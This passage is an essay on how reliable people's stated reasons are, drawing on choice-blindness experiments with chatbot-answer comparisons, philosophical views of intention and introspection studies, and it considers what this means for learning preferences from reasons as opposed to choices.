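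Wu tested the same weakness in people who compare chatbot answers. Fifty participants each judged 20 pairs and explained some of their choices. Four times each, Wu showed them an answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked why it was better. They objected to only 9 percent of these swaps. In 21 percent, they gave reasons that fitted the rejected answer. In 34.5 percent, their reasons fitted the answer they had actually chosen, so the original judgement had left some trace. The remaining 35.5 percent of responses were too vague to classify, like "Good response. I like it."

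The experiment shows that people, when asked, can give a reason that played no part in their choice. It doesn't show that a fifth of all stated reasons are invented, because ordinary data collection doesn't involve swapped answers. The vague replies may be the more common problem, because a method like ReCouPLe can't learn much from "I like it".

In Anscombe's view, a person's answer has special authority because people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. The stocking experiment is weaker evidence against this than it first appears. She was asking for a person's reason, but the position of the stockings was a cause, like the face at the window that makes someone knock over a cup. The shoppers were presumably trying to pick the best pair, and they could have known that without knowing what made the right-hand pair seem best. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also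 argues that sceptics about the experiment have misidentified what we should be able to learn by introspection.

A robot sent to buy stockings would do better to learn from the reasons the shoppers gave than from their choices. A reward function fitted only to the choices would favour whichever stockings were on the right, while the stated reasons would at least direct the robot towards good stockings. But if Davidson is right that a person's reason for an action is the desire and belief that caused it, people could sometimes be as wrong about their reasons as the shoppers were about the effect of position.

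More recent evidence suggests greater self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, which differed in nine features such as size and kitchen quality. The participants then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The correlation between their reports and the weights that best explained their choices averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For choices between films, the average was 0.57. About half the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about how they had combined the features.

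Other participants saw all of someone's choices and tried to work out what had mattered to that person. They were less accurate than the person was, which suggests that people weren't simply inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

Morris and colleagues could check these reports only because a statistical model had recovered the weights from the comparisons. The model could do so because the researchers varied the nine features from one choice to the next, whereas size and colour always went together in the robot's training data. Comparisons can therefore show which features mattered to someone, if the options vary enough. The conditions also favoured accurate reports, since the features were on the screen, whereas someone who has just put down a cup of coffee has no list of possible reasons to choose from.

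A stated reason can be useful even if people sometimes give the wrong one. Suppose people in the coffee example name their true reason 80 percent of the time and each of the other two 10 percent of the time. If someone says they were protecting the electronics, the probability of that reason rises from 33 to 80 percent. No number of further trips through the same room would achieve this. If they then take the long way round a tablet on a dry floor, the probability rises to 94 percent. It would rise by the same amount if they chose the film of that trip instead.

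But the timing of the question matters, because someone who has just chosen between two films may mention a wet floor they never noticed on the way to the desk.
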